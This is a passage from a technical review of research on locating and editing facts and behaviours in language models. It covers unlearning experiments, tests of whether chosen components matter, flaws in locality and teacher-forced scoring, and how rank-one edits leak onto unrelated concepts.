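Neither experiment rules out the original assumption, because the selectors may have missed the right components, and an edit at the true storage location might have worked clearly better. Nobody knows that location in an ordinary model, and comparing selectors only shows whether they agree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store some facts.

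They worked on unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The facts were question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and the procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on 90 percent of the pairs.
2. Pick a random 10 percent of the output vectors in the MLP layers, and train the model on the remaining pairs while changing only those vectors. The new facts must then depend on changes to those vectors.
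3. Unlearn these last facts, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

Targeting the true vectors gave no measurable advantage over targeting random ones. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two models and scored the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, so that no method could score well just because of when it was stopped. With one common method on Llama 3.1 8B, the true vectors scored 0.619 and the random ones 0.625. The $p$-values were above 0.3 in all the comparisons.

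They then considered whether the training signal was too indirect for the right location to help. All four methods use only the model's final output or internal representations, and don't specify what the MLP layers should produce. So they trained the vectors to make each MLP layer's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never been trained on the facts. Changing the wrong vectors brought the model about as close to that target as changing the right ones.

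This is strong evidence that editing a fact doesn't require finding the particular vectors that store it. It is weaker evidence that the choice of layer doesn't matter, because both sets were random samples from the entire model. Each set included vectors at every depth, so a substitute for almost any storing vector was available nearby. An edit confined to a handful of neurons in one layer would have fewer substitutes available.

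### Looking a fact up and putting it into words

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier work targeted the wrong components and used tests that were too easy. Recalling a fact takes at least two stages. Early MLP layers look up information about the subject and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the final answer, so they may favour the later stage. If an edit changes only that stage, the model still looks up the old fact and could give it in answer to a differently worded question.

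They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with facts from CounterFact and the sports of 1,567 athletes. For the athletes, they trained probes to predict each one's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they took the MLPs of those layers as the lookup components. For CounterFact, they first found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that most affect the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components, and compared the lookup set with traced and random sets of equal size.

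The different choices did about equally well at editing facts on the prompts used for training, but their results differed when Guo and colleagues asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. After edits to the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, the lookup edits beat every other choice by more than 40 percent in how often the model picked the new sport. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in a related task, in which the model had to unlearn which athletes play basketball. In the first two columns, lower scores are better, and guessing would give 25 percent on the multiple-choice version, which has four options.

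| Components trained | Basketball players, usual prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The attribution patching row shows the clearest case of an edit that succeeds but isn't robust. After that edit, the model never gave the right sport on the usual prompt but picked it from a list 76.7 percent of the time. Training the whole model did almost as well as training the lookup layers, though it lowered general knowledge by about two points. The lookup edit's lead is therefore mostly over the other narrow edits.

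Editing random components failed even on the usual prompt, which seems to contradict the experiments with random heads and vectors. Part of the reason may be that Guo and colleagues tuned the training settings for causal tracing, lookup and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random sets.

They also tried to recover the old facts by retraining the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Models edited at traced components recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten sports, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20 percent. Models with edits to random components or to the whole network resisted relearning nearly as well as the lookup models did, so this comparison, too, is mainly evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit.

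Measurements inside the edited models support the proposed explanation. After edits at traced components, probes could still read the athletes' original sports from the early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy. The probes were least accurate after lookup edits. Guo and colleagues also checked which weights changed during training with each selector. This evidence is weaker, because training with causal tracing changed only slightly more of the weights in the MLPs that extract facts (0.15 percent) than in those that look them up (0.13 percent).

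Guo and colleagues present their findings as a correction to Hase and colleagues, but the practical advice is similar. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer works better than editing the layer that tracing identifies for each fact, and the lookup components are early MLP layers. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, these components contained about 1.1 billion weights. The results therefore support choosing the right stage of the computation to edit, but they don't show that anyone can find the right few neurons.

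### Control, storage and robustness

Distinguishing the places that can control an answer from those that store the information behind it resolves most of the disagreement. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an editor can change an answer without touching the components that produced it. For example, if an early layer writes the information that leads to "Tokyo", a later layer can add a stronger push towards "Los Angeles", and the model will give the new answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME overrides stored facts in roughly this way, since one edited layer can outweigh what five or ten others have contributed. They also note that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and reordering layers badly damages a model.

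A test of edit success only measures whether the edit is strong enough to change the model's output on a certain kind of prompt. The early layer still writes the old information, and a multiple-choice question or a little retraining may let the model use it in another way. So where the information is stored can affect whether an edit lasts, even when it doesn't affect whether the edit succeeds. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found this pattern in vectors that encode concrete concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their use, whereas ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attack.

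The most direct evidence comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). Like Lee and colleagues, they planted facts in known places, in this case the personal details of invented people, in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5 percent of the available weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the pattern of changes distinguished the weights that held the forgotten details from all the others, with 0.5 being no better than chance. Three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, and an oracle method that was given the right weights scored about 0.91.

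One of the three, MemFlex, uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. In the larger model, it matched the oracle on several standard measures for email addresses. After either edit, the model reproduced only 1.6 percent of the forgotten text, its top predictions for the other people's details stayed correct, and its general-knowledge score fell by 1.5 points. However, MemFlex reduced the probability of those correct predictions almost to zero, and checking only the top answer would not reveal this. Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the edited models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. The MemFlex models leaked many of them, and the oracle models leaked the fewest of all.

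However, for phone numbers and driver's licences, another of the existing methods, SimNPO, resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although it barely targeted the right weights. In the larger model, this came with a loss of 25 to 31 points of general knowledge. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so the objective, and not just the location, could explain its results. Applying the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights, and then attacking both models, would show whether targeting the weights that store the information makes an edit last.

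Choosing where to edit also seems to matter more as edits get smaller. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) applies the same intervention to selected parts of a model and to random sets of the same size, then measures how much hazardous knowledge the model loses. The selected parts did substantially better when the sets were small or medium-sized. With larger sets the difference often shrank, because a large random set is likely to include some of the relevant components. This fits the truthfulness experiment, where 16 random heads were usually enough, but only about a fifth of heads were enough on their own.

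Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried four ways of locating weights or features before removing knowledge and found no clear advantage over untargeted edits, though some of their comparisons were inconclusive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes that whether locating helps depends on the task. Training can shift a behaviour from some components to others, so the components located before an edit may no longer be the right ones by the time the edit is finished. MLP components that hold knowledge shift less than attention components that carry out skills, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, so locating should help more with facts than with skills. That would explain why lookup layers were good targets and probed heads were not especially good ones, but it doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues found no advantage in editing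 the place where facts were actually stored, since their facts were in MLP layers too.

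## How can one check that the chosen components matter?

Every selection method produces a ranking, even if the top components have nothing to do with the behaviour. If editing the top 20 neurons changes the model's answer, that result could support three different claims about the neurons, each of which needs its own test.

### Sufficient, specific and necessary

A set of components is **sufficient** for an edit if changing only those components produces the intended effect. One tests this by making the edit. For example, if changing only five neurons makes the model answer "Los Angeles" as intended, those neurons are sufficient.

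The set is **specific** if the same kind of change to random components does not produce the effect. The best test is a **layer-matched control**, which edits as many randomly chosen components in each layer as the set has there. Choosing random components from anywhere in the model is a weaker test, because they might fail only because they are in the wrong layers. In the truthfulness experiment, the probed attention heads were sufficient but not specific, since trained edits to random heads worked nearly as well.

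The set is **necessary** if nothing else will do. To test this for an edit, one leaves the chosen components alone and tries to get the same effect from the others. To test it for the behaviour itself, one ablates the chosen components and checks whether the behaviour disappears. (People who study circuits also use "sufficient" in another sense, for a set that keeps the behaviour going when everything else is ablated. That concerns how the model produces a behaviour, which may differ from how someone can change it.)

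A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary if the model has another route to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The output still equals X if either node is ablated, so each node is sufficient but not necessary. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because each is a single node. But forcing A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if the output depended only on B. The same test on B shows that the output doesn't depend only on A. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the routes in this way.

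Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such ideas into statistical tests and ran them on six published circuits. One test compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. Another knocks the circuit out and checks whether the rest of the model still has any information relevant to the task. The last looks for connections the circuit doesn't need. The two circuits that had been written into models by hand passed every test. Of the four that researchers had found in trained models, none matched the full model, and only the circuit for continuing repeated text passed the knock-out test. All four still differed greatly from random subnetworks. The significance of that difference depends on how the random subnetworks are drawn, which Shi and colleagues vary on purpose to make their tests easier or harder.

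### Seven selectors on five models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran the most thorough comparison of selectors for weight edits. They zero single rows of a model's weight matrices and call these rows "neuron rows" or just "neurons", a different use of "neuron" from the rest of this discussion. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million such rows. Some are the input vectors of MLP neurons. Each neuron has two, and zeroing either one ablates the neuron by setting its activation to zero. Other rows each produce one coordinate of a layer's output or of an attention head's queries, keys or values.

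The first test was about language in general. If a selector ranks rows well, zeroing the rows at the bottom of its ranking should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues measured harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between at each step. They compared these seven selectors:

- random scores
- the average size of the row's weights
- Wanda, which multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs
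- the row's average activation
- integrated gradients
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the layers and divides it among the rows
- the average of the last two methods' rankings

They also checked how reproducible each ranking was by computing it from 8 text samples and again from 128. Reproducibility is a common and easy substitute for a real test. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after zeroing the 30 percent of rows that each selector ranked lowest. The unedited model's perplexity is 10.6.

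| Selector | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Random | – | 762,286 |

Wanda had the most reproducible ranking but one of the worst results. Its scores depend mostly on the weights, which are the same whatever text one runs through the model. A ranking can therefore be reproducible without identifying the components that matter.

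Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than guessing every token with equal probability. Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the highest-ranked rows and scored each selector by the gap between the two perplexities. LRP has by far the largest gap on this model (8.3 million), but a gap that large is mostly the difference between two destroyed models. The perplexities after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows are more informative. Even the model with the best of these was badly damaged, with its average accuracy on eight tasks falling from 0.67 to 0.39.

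Measured by perplexity, LRP's whole advantage over random scores seems to come from the layers it picks. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP did, perplexity was 459, which is better than LRP's own 830. The control also did better on Qwen3-8B, by a smaller margin (649 against 724). Integrated gradients did much better than its own layer-matched control (98 against 1,301), so its choice of rows within each layer did matter. Comparing both methods only with random rows from anywhere in the model would have hidden this difference.

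### Making a model refuse

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by only zeroing rows. They took 64 pairs of prompts per topic, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. For each prompt, they compared the scores of tokens that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") with those of tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure"). They then ranked the rows by how much more strongly each one pushed towards compliance on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, minus a penalty for rows the model relies on for ordinary text. They zeroed the top-ranked rows.

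In Llama 3.1 8B, editing rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or the two combined raised the refusal rate on requests about hate and crime to between 0.82 and 0.95. The unedited model refused 0.488 of the hate requests, and editing rows chosen by average activation lowered that rate to 0.124. The rows chosen by the first three methods are therefore sufficient to raise refusal, though each figure is the best of 36 settings. Neighbouring settings came within about 0.2 of the best.

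These are large edits for model editing. For hate and crime, the LRP edit zeroes 2 percent of all rows, or about 27,500. Most of these rows are probably the input vectors of MLP neurons, since those make up 77.6 percent of LRP's top 1 percent.

Eswar and colleagues tested the specificity of the LRP edits against layer-matched random controls, with three draws for each topic. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

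| Topic | Rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Random rows, same layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.540 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.662 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.455 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.765 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

The controls fell short by 0.46 to 0.77, which is good evidence that the particular rows matter here, not just the layers. But some of these differences overstate the edit's effect. On hate, editing random rows lowered refusal below the unedited model's 0.488, so refusal with the LRP edit was 0.54 higher than in the control but only 0.33 higher than in the unedited model.

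The medical edit has the largest difference but is probably the weakest evidence. Zeroing 10 percent of the rows left the model unable to solve any problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, even when LRP chose the rows. In a separate run, zeroing only 2 percent of rows at random had the same effect. A model with 10 percent of its rows zeroed at random may therefore be unable to write a coherent refusal, whatever those rows did. The real edit also has an advantage over the control, because its penalty term protects the rows that ordinary text depends on. A stricter control would also protect those rows.

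Eswar and colleagues' results suggest that the rows aren't necessary, though they did not test this. LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, yet on all four chat models they tried, only about 6 to 11 percent of the rows in one method's top 1 percent were also in the other's (a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 percent). They conclude that many interchangeable sets of rows can produce refusal.

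That is plausible, but counting rows could exaggerate the difference between the two edits. If LRP picks one of a neuron's two input vectors and integrated gradients picks the other, the methods share no row but still ablate the same neuron. Counting the neurons that both edits switch off would show how much the row count exaggerates the difference.

Which selector worked better also depended on the model. Integrated gradients beat LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better on about half the topics. A selector therefore needs testing on each new model.

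### The same edit on harder prompts

The apparent precision of the refusal edits depends almost entirely on the choice of harmless test prompts. The edited Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 8% of the harmless requests matched to the hate and crime prompts, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Judged by these two results alone, the edit would seem to have made the model refuse harmful requests and changed little else.

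Eswar and colleagues then used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The unedited model refused 30% of these, and the edited models refused between 57% and 88%, depending on the topic and selector. So the edits made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the matched prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal this. After the hate and crime edits, accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 51% by between 22 and 34 percentage points, a loss whose size was not apparent from perplexity.

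The random edits for hate and crime, which zeroed 1 percent of the rows or less, lowered accuracy on GSM8K (0.43 to 0.50) even more than the selected edits did. The loss in maths therefore looks like a general effect of deleting rows, which careful selection reduces. But much of the over-refusal comes from the rows that install the refusal, since random rows raised it only to 0.46, compared with 0.66 to 0.88 for the selected rows on the same two topics.

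The scoring is also open to doubt, because the selectors were designed to find rows that affect the first words of a refusal, and the classifier that scored the answers is sensitive to the same kind of wording. A model that had only learned to open with "Unfortunately" could do well on both. This is less likely because the edits also raised refusal on SorryBench, a separate set of requests covering 45 kinds of harm, but scoring the content of the whole answer would be a better check.

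### What the locality prompts leave out

Benchmarks for factual edits have similar gaps. CounterFact's locality test changes only the subject, so an edit that makes the model answer "Los Angeles" to every question about the Olympics can pass. KnowEdit's test changes almost only the relation, so an edit that makes the model place every sporting event in Los Angeles can pass.

Pan and colleagues think CounterFact's design hid a serious weakness of ROME for this reason. When they edited GPT-J with ROME and asked it about other relations of the same subject, the model kept only 37.4 percent of its original answers.

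Many studies also measure locality by comparing the edited model's answers with the correct answers, rather than with the model's own answers before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset's answer on only about 33 percent of the locality questions in ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions. On the rest, the model had no correct answer for an edit to preserve.

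Measuring locality by the share of correct answer tokens can make an edited model appear to have preserved its knowledge better than if it had not been edited. After MEMIT made 2,000 edits at once, that share rose from 38.5 to 43.4 percent on ZsRE's locality questions, but the edited model's most probable next token matched the original model's on only 43.6 percent of the questions.

CounterFact's usual score only checks whether the old object is still more probable than the new one, so it misses any change that doesn't involve those two objects. MEMIT has a setting for how strongly it protects other knowledge. When Liu and colleagues varied it by a factor of 10,000, the usual score moved by only 2.6 points (from 87.1 to 89.7), while agreement with the original model's top token moved from 74.1 to 95.4 percent.

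They recommend comparing the model before and after the edit, either by the distance between its two probability distributions or by how many of its top $k$ tokens are the same:

$$\text{Overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q, M) \cap S_k(q, M')|}{k}$$

Here $S_k(q, M)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens that model $M$ gives for question $q$. The measure may be too strict, because it compares only the first token of the answer. A model that used to begin "The father was played by" and now begins with the actor's name has changed its style but kept the fact. Still, the measure is much more consistent across datasets than the old ones, which are based on correct answers. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods on both datasets, the two rankings by top-token agreement were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). With the old measures, the correlations were 0.28 and −0.09,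 so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on the other.

General exams don't distinguish well between editing methods. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that models edited with most methods score about the same as the unedited model on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while questions written specifically to test locality separate the methods more clearly.

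### Scoring with the answer supplied

Measures of edit success can also overstate it. Editing studies often use **teacher forcing**, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer's tokens and checks whether the model predicts each next one. Suppose an edit meant to change a model's answer to "Los Angeles" fails, and the model still predicts "Tokyo". It gets the first token wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Los" and almost any model continues with "Angeles", so the failed edit scores 50 percent. On the ZsRE questions where Llama 3 8B's own answer disagreed with the dataset, Liu and colleagues found that the model still got 37.6 percent of the tokens right under teacher forcing.

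Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such habits inflate the results in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They collected questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the models to give the right answers, one at a time, and scored each edit in two ways. The usual method gives the model only the question, feeds it the correct answer's tokens as it predicts, stops at that answer's length and counts the matching tokens. The realistic method adds a task instruction, lets the model write until it stops by itself and has another language model judge the result.

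The average success rate of six editing methods was about 96 percent under the usual scoring, but 38.5 percent for Llama 2 7B under the realistic scoring. Two methods that store edits in added memory lower the second average, with scores of 1.2 and 21.6 percent. ROME and MEMIT, which change the original weights, scored 58.5 and 55.2 percent, so they also lost about 40 points.

Teacher forcing inflated ROME's score less than cutting off the answer did when Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. With the task instruction in the prompt, the score fell from 0.930 to 0.851 when the model had to produce its own tokens instead of being given the correct ones. It fell from 0.783 to 0.556 when the judge saw the whole answer instead of only its first few tokens. Cutting the text off at the length of the correct answer hides damage because edited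 models often give the right answer and then add repetition or false statements. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Testing one edit at a time also misses damage. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row with ROME or MEMIT, the models gave the new answer to at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions and had lost nearly all of their unrelated answers.

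### Randomly initialised networks

The controls so far test an edit. Researchers can also test the evidence for choosing the components by running the method that selected them on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control, arguing that methods for studying neural networks produce false findings similar to one from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them.

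The procedure is simple. Compute a statistic $T$ on the trained model, such as the accuracy of a probe. Then randomise the weights, repeat the whole analysis, and do this $B$ times. The $p$-value depends on how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05.

In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the map coordinates of places. They clearly beat the controls in the trained model's last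 layers, although its token embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance.

The trained layers may still contain the information despite these results. But much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can find it there too. A high probing score for an attention head therefore shows very little about what the head learned to do. A better measure for choosing heads would be the difference between the trained head's probing score and that of its randomised version.

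Beating a random network is a weak test, by the paper's own account, and it can't replace a layer-matched control. A random network has no factual recall or refusal behaviour to edit. Passing the test also doesn't show whether other components would have worked equally well, which was the problem with nodes A and B.

### A checklist for edits

Eswar and colleagues propose that studies report sufficiency, specificity, the cost to general abilities and results on more than one kind of model. Adding what the benchmark studies found gives a somewhat longer list:

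- Make the same edit to random components, with the same number in each layer, the same training or tuning and several draws. Report the unedited model next to both.
- To claim that the components are necessary, try to get the same effect without them.
- Test locality on the same subject with other relations, on other subjects with the same relation, and on prompts that closely resemble the target but should not change.
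- Compare the edited model with its own earlier answers and probabilities, not with a list of correct answers.
- Let the model write its whole answer without help.
- Measure general abilities such as maths after both the real edit and the random one.
- If a probe or a similar method chose the components, run it on randomised copies of the model too.
- Choose the settings on one set of prompts, report results on another, and repeat the edit on a second model.

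## Why does an edit change unrelated concepts?

All text passes through the same weights, so an edit made for one fact is still there when the model answers questions about others. It can change those answers in four ways:

- The edited neurons may fire for several concepts.
- Their output vectors may promote several concepts, even if the neurons fire for only one.
- The edit may depend only on the subject of a question, so that it affects every other question about that subject.
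- Later layers may turn a small unwanted change into a different answer.

### How much of an edit leaks

When an edit changes the output weights of one MLP layer, we can calculate how much of the change carries over to another text. The activations of all the layer's neurons at one token form a list $k$, which editors call the **key**. This key is different from $k_i$, the input vector of a single neuron. The layer's output is $Wk$, where the columns of $W$ are the neurons' output vectors.

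Suppose the layer should add an extra vector $v$ to its output when it gets the key $k$, for example a vector that leads to "Los Angeles". The smallest change to the weights that does this is

$$W' = W + \frac{v\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

In this rank-one edit, the shift in each neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. Now take another text, with the key $k'$. The layer's output for that text becomes

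$$W'k' = Wk' + \frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}\, v$$

The other text therefore gets the same vector $v$, multiplied by a fraction that depends on how much the keys overlap. If the keys have equal length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the other text gets 30 percent of $v$ when the cosine is 0.3 and none when the keys are at right angles.

An MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.012. Only about 1 percent of an edit would leak between them, so leakage should fall mainly on related concepts, whose keys are more alike. Small overlaps can still add up over many edits. If the keys and the added vectors are all random, $n$ edits of equal size leave a total leak of about $\sqrt{n/4096}$ of one edit, or about half an edit after 1,000 edits. If the leaks all push in the same direction,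 1,000 of them add up to about 12 full edits.

The same calculation shows why changing fewer neurons doesn't necessarily make an edit more precise. If an editor changes the output vector of one neuron, a text that activates this neuron half as strongly as the edited fact does gets half of the change, however different the activations of the other neurons are. With five neurons, random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.375, compared with 0.012 for 4,096. An edit to a few neurons is precise only if those neurons are nearly inactive on unrelated text.

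### ROME's covariance term

Real keys are not random. Some neurons are active on most text, which makes even unrelated keys overlap. ROME corrects for this with a matrix $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys that Meng and colleagues collected from Wikipedia text. Let $k_*$ be the key for the edited subject and $v_*$ the output the layer should now give for it. The ROME update is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

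Among all the changes that give exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one has the smallest total squared leakage onto the Wikipedia keys. The fraction that reaches another key $k'$ is now

$$p(k_*, k') = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to activation patterns that are common across texts. Imagine a layer with two neurons. The first activates at 3 on nearly all text, and the second at 1 on half of it and −1 on the other half, so $C$ is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. The keys $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ share only the first neuron's activation. Without $C^{-1}$, 80 percent of an edit to one key also applies to the other, and with it, none does.

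But the correction can also increase leakage. For the unusual key $(0, 1)$, which shares only the less common part with $(3, 1)$, the leak rises from 10 to 50 percent. ROME minimises the damage to typical text, so the correction may increase the damage to unusual text that shares a rare pattern with the edited fact.

### Overlap between stored facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated the corrected fraction $p$ for all pairs among 128 facts, in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Larger models in the same family had less overlap, and later layers generally had more than earlier ones. In the last layer of two Llama 3 models, the angles between facts clustered around 90 degrees only after the correction.

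Hu and colleagues think the largest overlaps occur because the facts are closely related. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a $p$ of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One of the seven pairs was about the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. According to the paper, editing this layer to make Mayakovsky a native French speaker would do the same to Bukovsky.

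However, in all seven pairs, including Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, the subjects end in the same letters or digits. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first-layer MLP receives only the current token. Two subjects with the same last token would then have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the keys also reflect the earlier words, so this overlap should be weaker there.

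Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME. The probability of correct answers to unrelated questions kept falling until the model lost those facts. The researchers conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Their formula does show that overlapping keys are enough to cause damage, but keys can overlap for reasons other than superposition, such as a shared word ending. The overlaps also average about zero, so the unintended changes from different edits should partly cancel. That makes it less clear that overlap alone explains why models break down after only dozens or hundreds of edits.

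In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J with the ripple-effect benchmark. On average, the edits changed 64.7 percent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Changes were more common when a fact's key was closer to the edited key, and when the facts that should stay fixed had keys close to one another. The leakage formula predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across existing facts, since Huang and colleagues didn't vary the distance themselves.

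More direct evidence comes from *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes embeddings that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, so most edits do not share parameters. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared an updated embedding with another edit. These facts accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits, a failure rate of 11 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent for the rest. These failures were edits that damaged each other, but scores on unrelated facts were similar in both groups.

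An editor can also eliminate the leak onto chosen keys, which *SUIT* (2025) describes AlphaEdit as doing by projection. The closer the edited key is to a protected key, the larger the change to the weights must be, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two keys. The change is 5 percent larger at a cosine of 0.3 and seven times as large at 0.99. A larger change could leak more onto keys that the editor didn't protect.

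### Neurons that fire for many concepts

Keys overlap when the same neurons are active for different texts. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied neurons connected to many concepts in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They grouped SAE features with similar meanings and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. Over 33 percent of the strongly connected neurons were connected to only one or two groups, but a few were connected to more than 500. They then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 20 and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved towards the connected concepts.

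Neurons with more connections generally had larger effects. However, masking neurons with over 500 connections (turning their activation down) had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections, while amplifying them had a much greater effect than amplifying the others.

Masking and amplifying should differ somewhat in effect, because setting an activation to zero changes it by its own size, while multiplying it by 20 changes it by 19 times as much. But this is true of every neuron, so it can't explain why masking the most connected neurons had unusually small effects and amplifying them had unusually large ones. Perhaps other neurons can compensate for a missing activation but can't cancel one far above its normal range. Adding and subtracting equal amounts would be a fairer comparison. A small effect from ablating a neuron doesn't show that it is safe to amplify.

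### One word with two meanings

A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank" rather than mixing two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much of this apparent mixing comes from shared words. They compared MLP activations, which are the same kind of vector as ROME's keys, at 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings.

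In all nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with two meanings produced more overlap than two words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the synonyms. The effect was strongest in early layers. Hu and colleagues' pairs of facts fit this pattern, as do some weaker overlaps they found in GPT-2 Large, such as 0.41 between the Honda S2000 and Windows 2000.

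Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron **sense-selective** if its average activation differed between a word's two meanings by more than two standard deviations, and **sense-blind** if it was fairly active but differed by less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons were sense-selective. For each of 53 words, they ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity on sentences using each meaning. Their specificity score is the difference between the two changes.

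| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Selective for meaning A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |

The average specificity for the two selective groups is 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group. This ratio is easy to misread because the score is a difference, so an ablation with almost no effect scores low, and ablating the sense-blind neurons had almost no effect on either meaning. Most of the evidence comes from meaning B. The result for meaning A is weak because ablating random neurons changed perplexity slightly more (0.64 against 0.55), though in the opposite direction.

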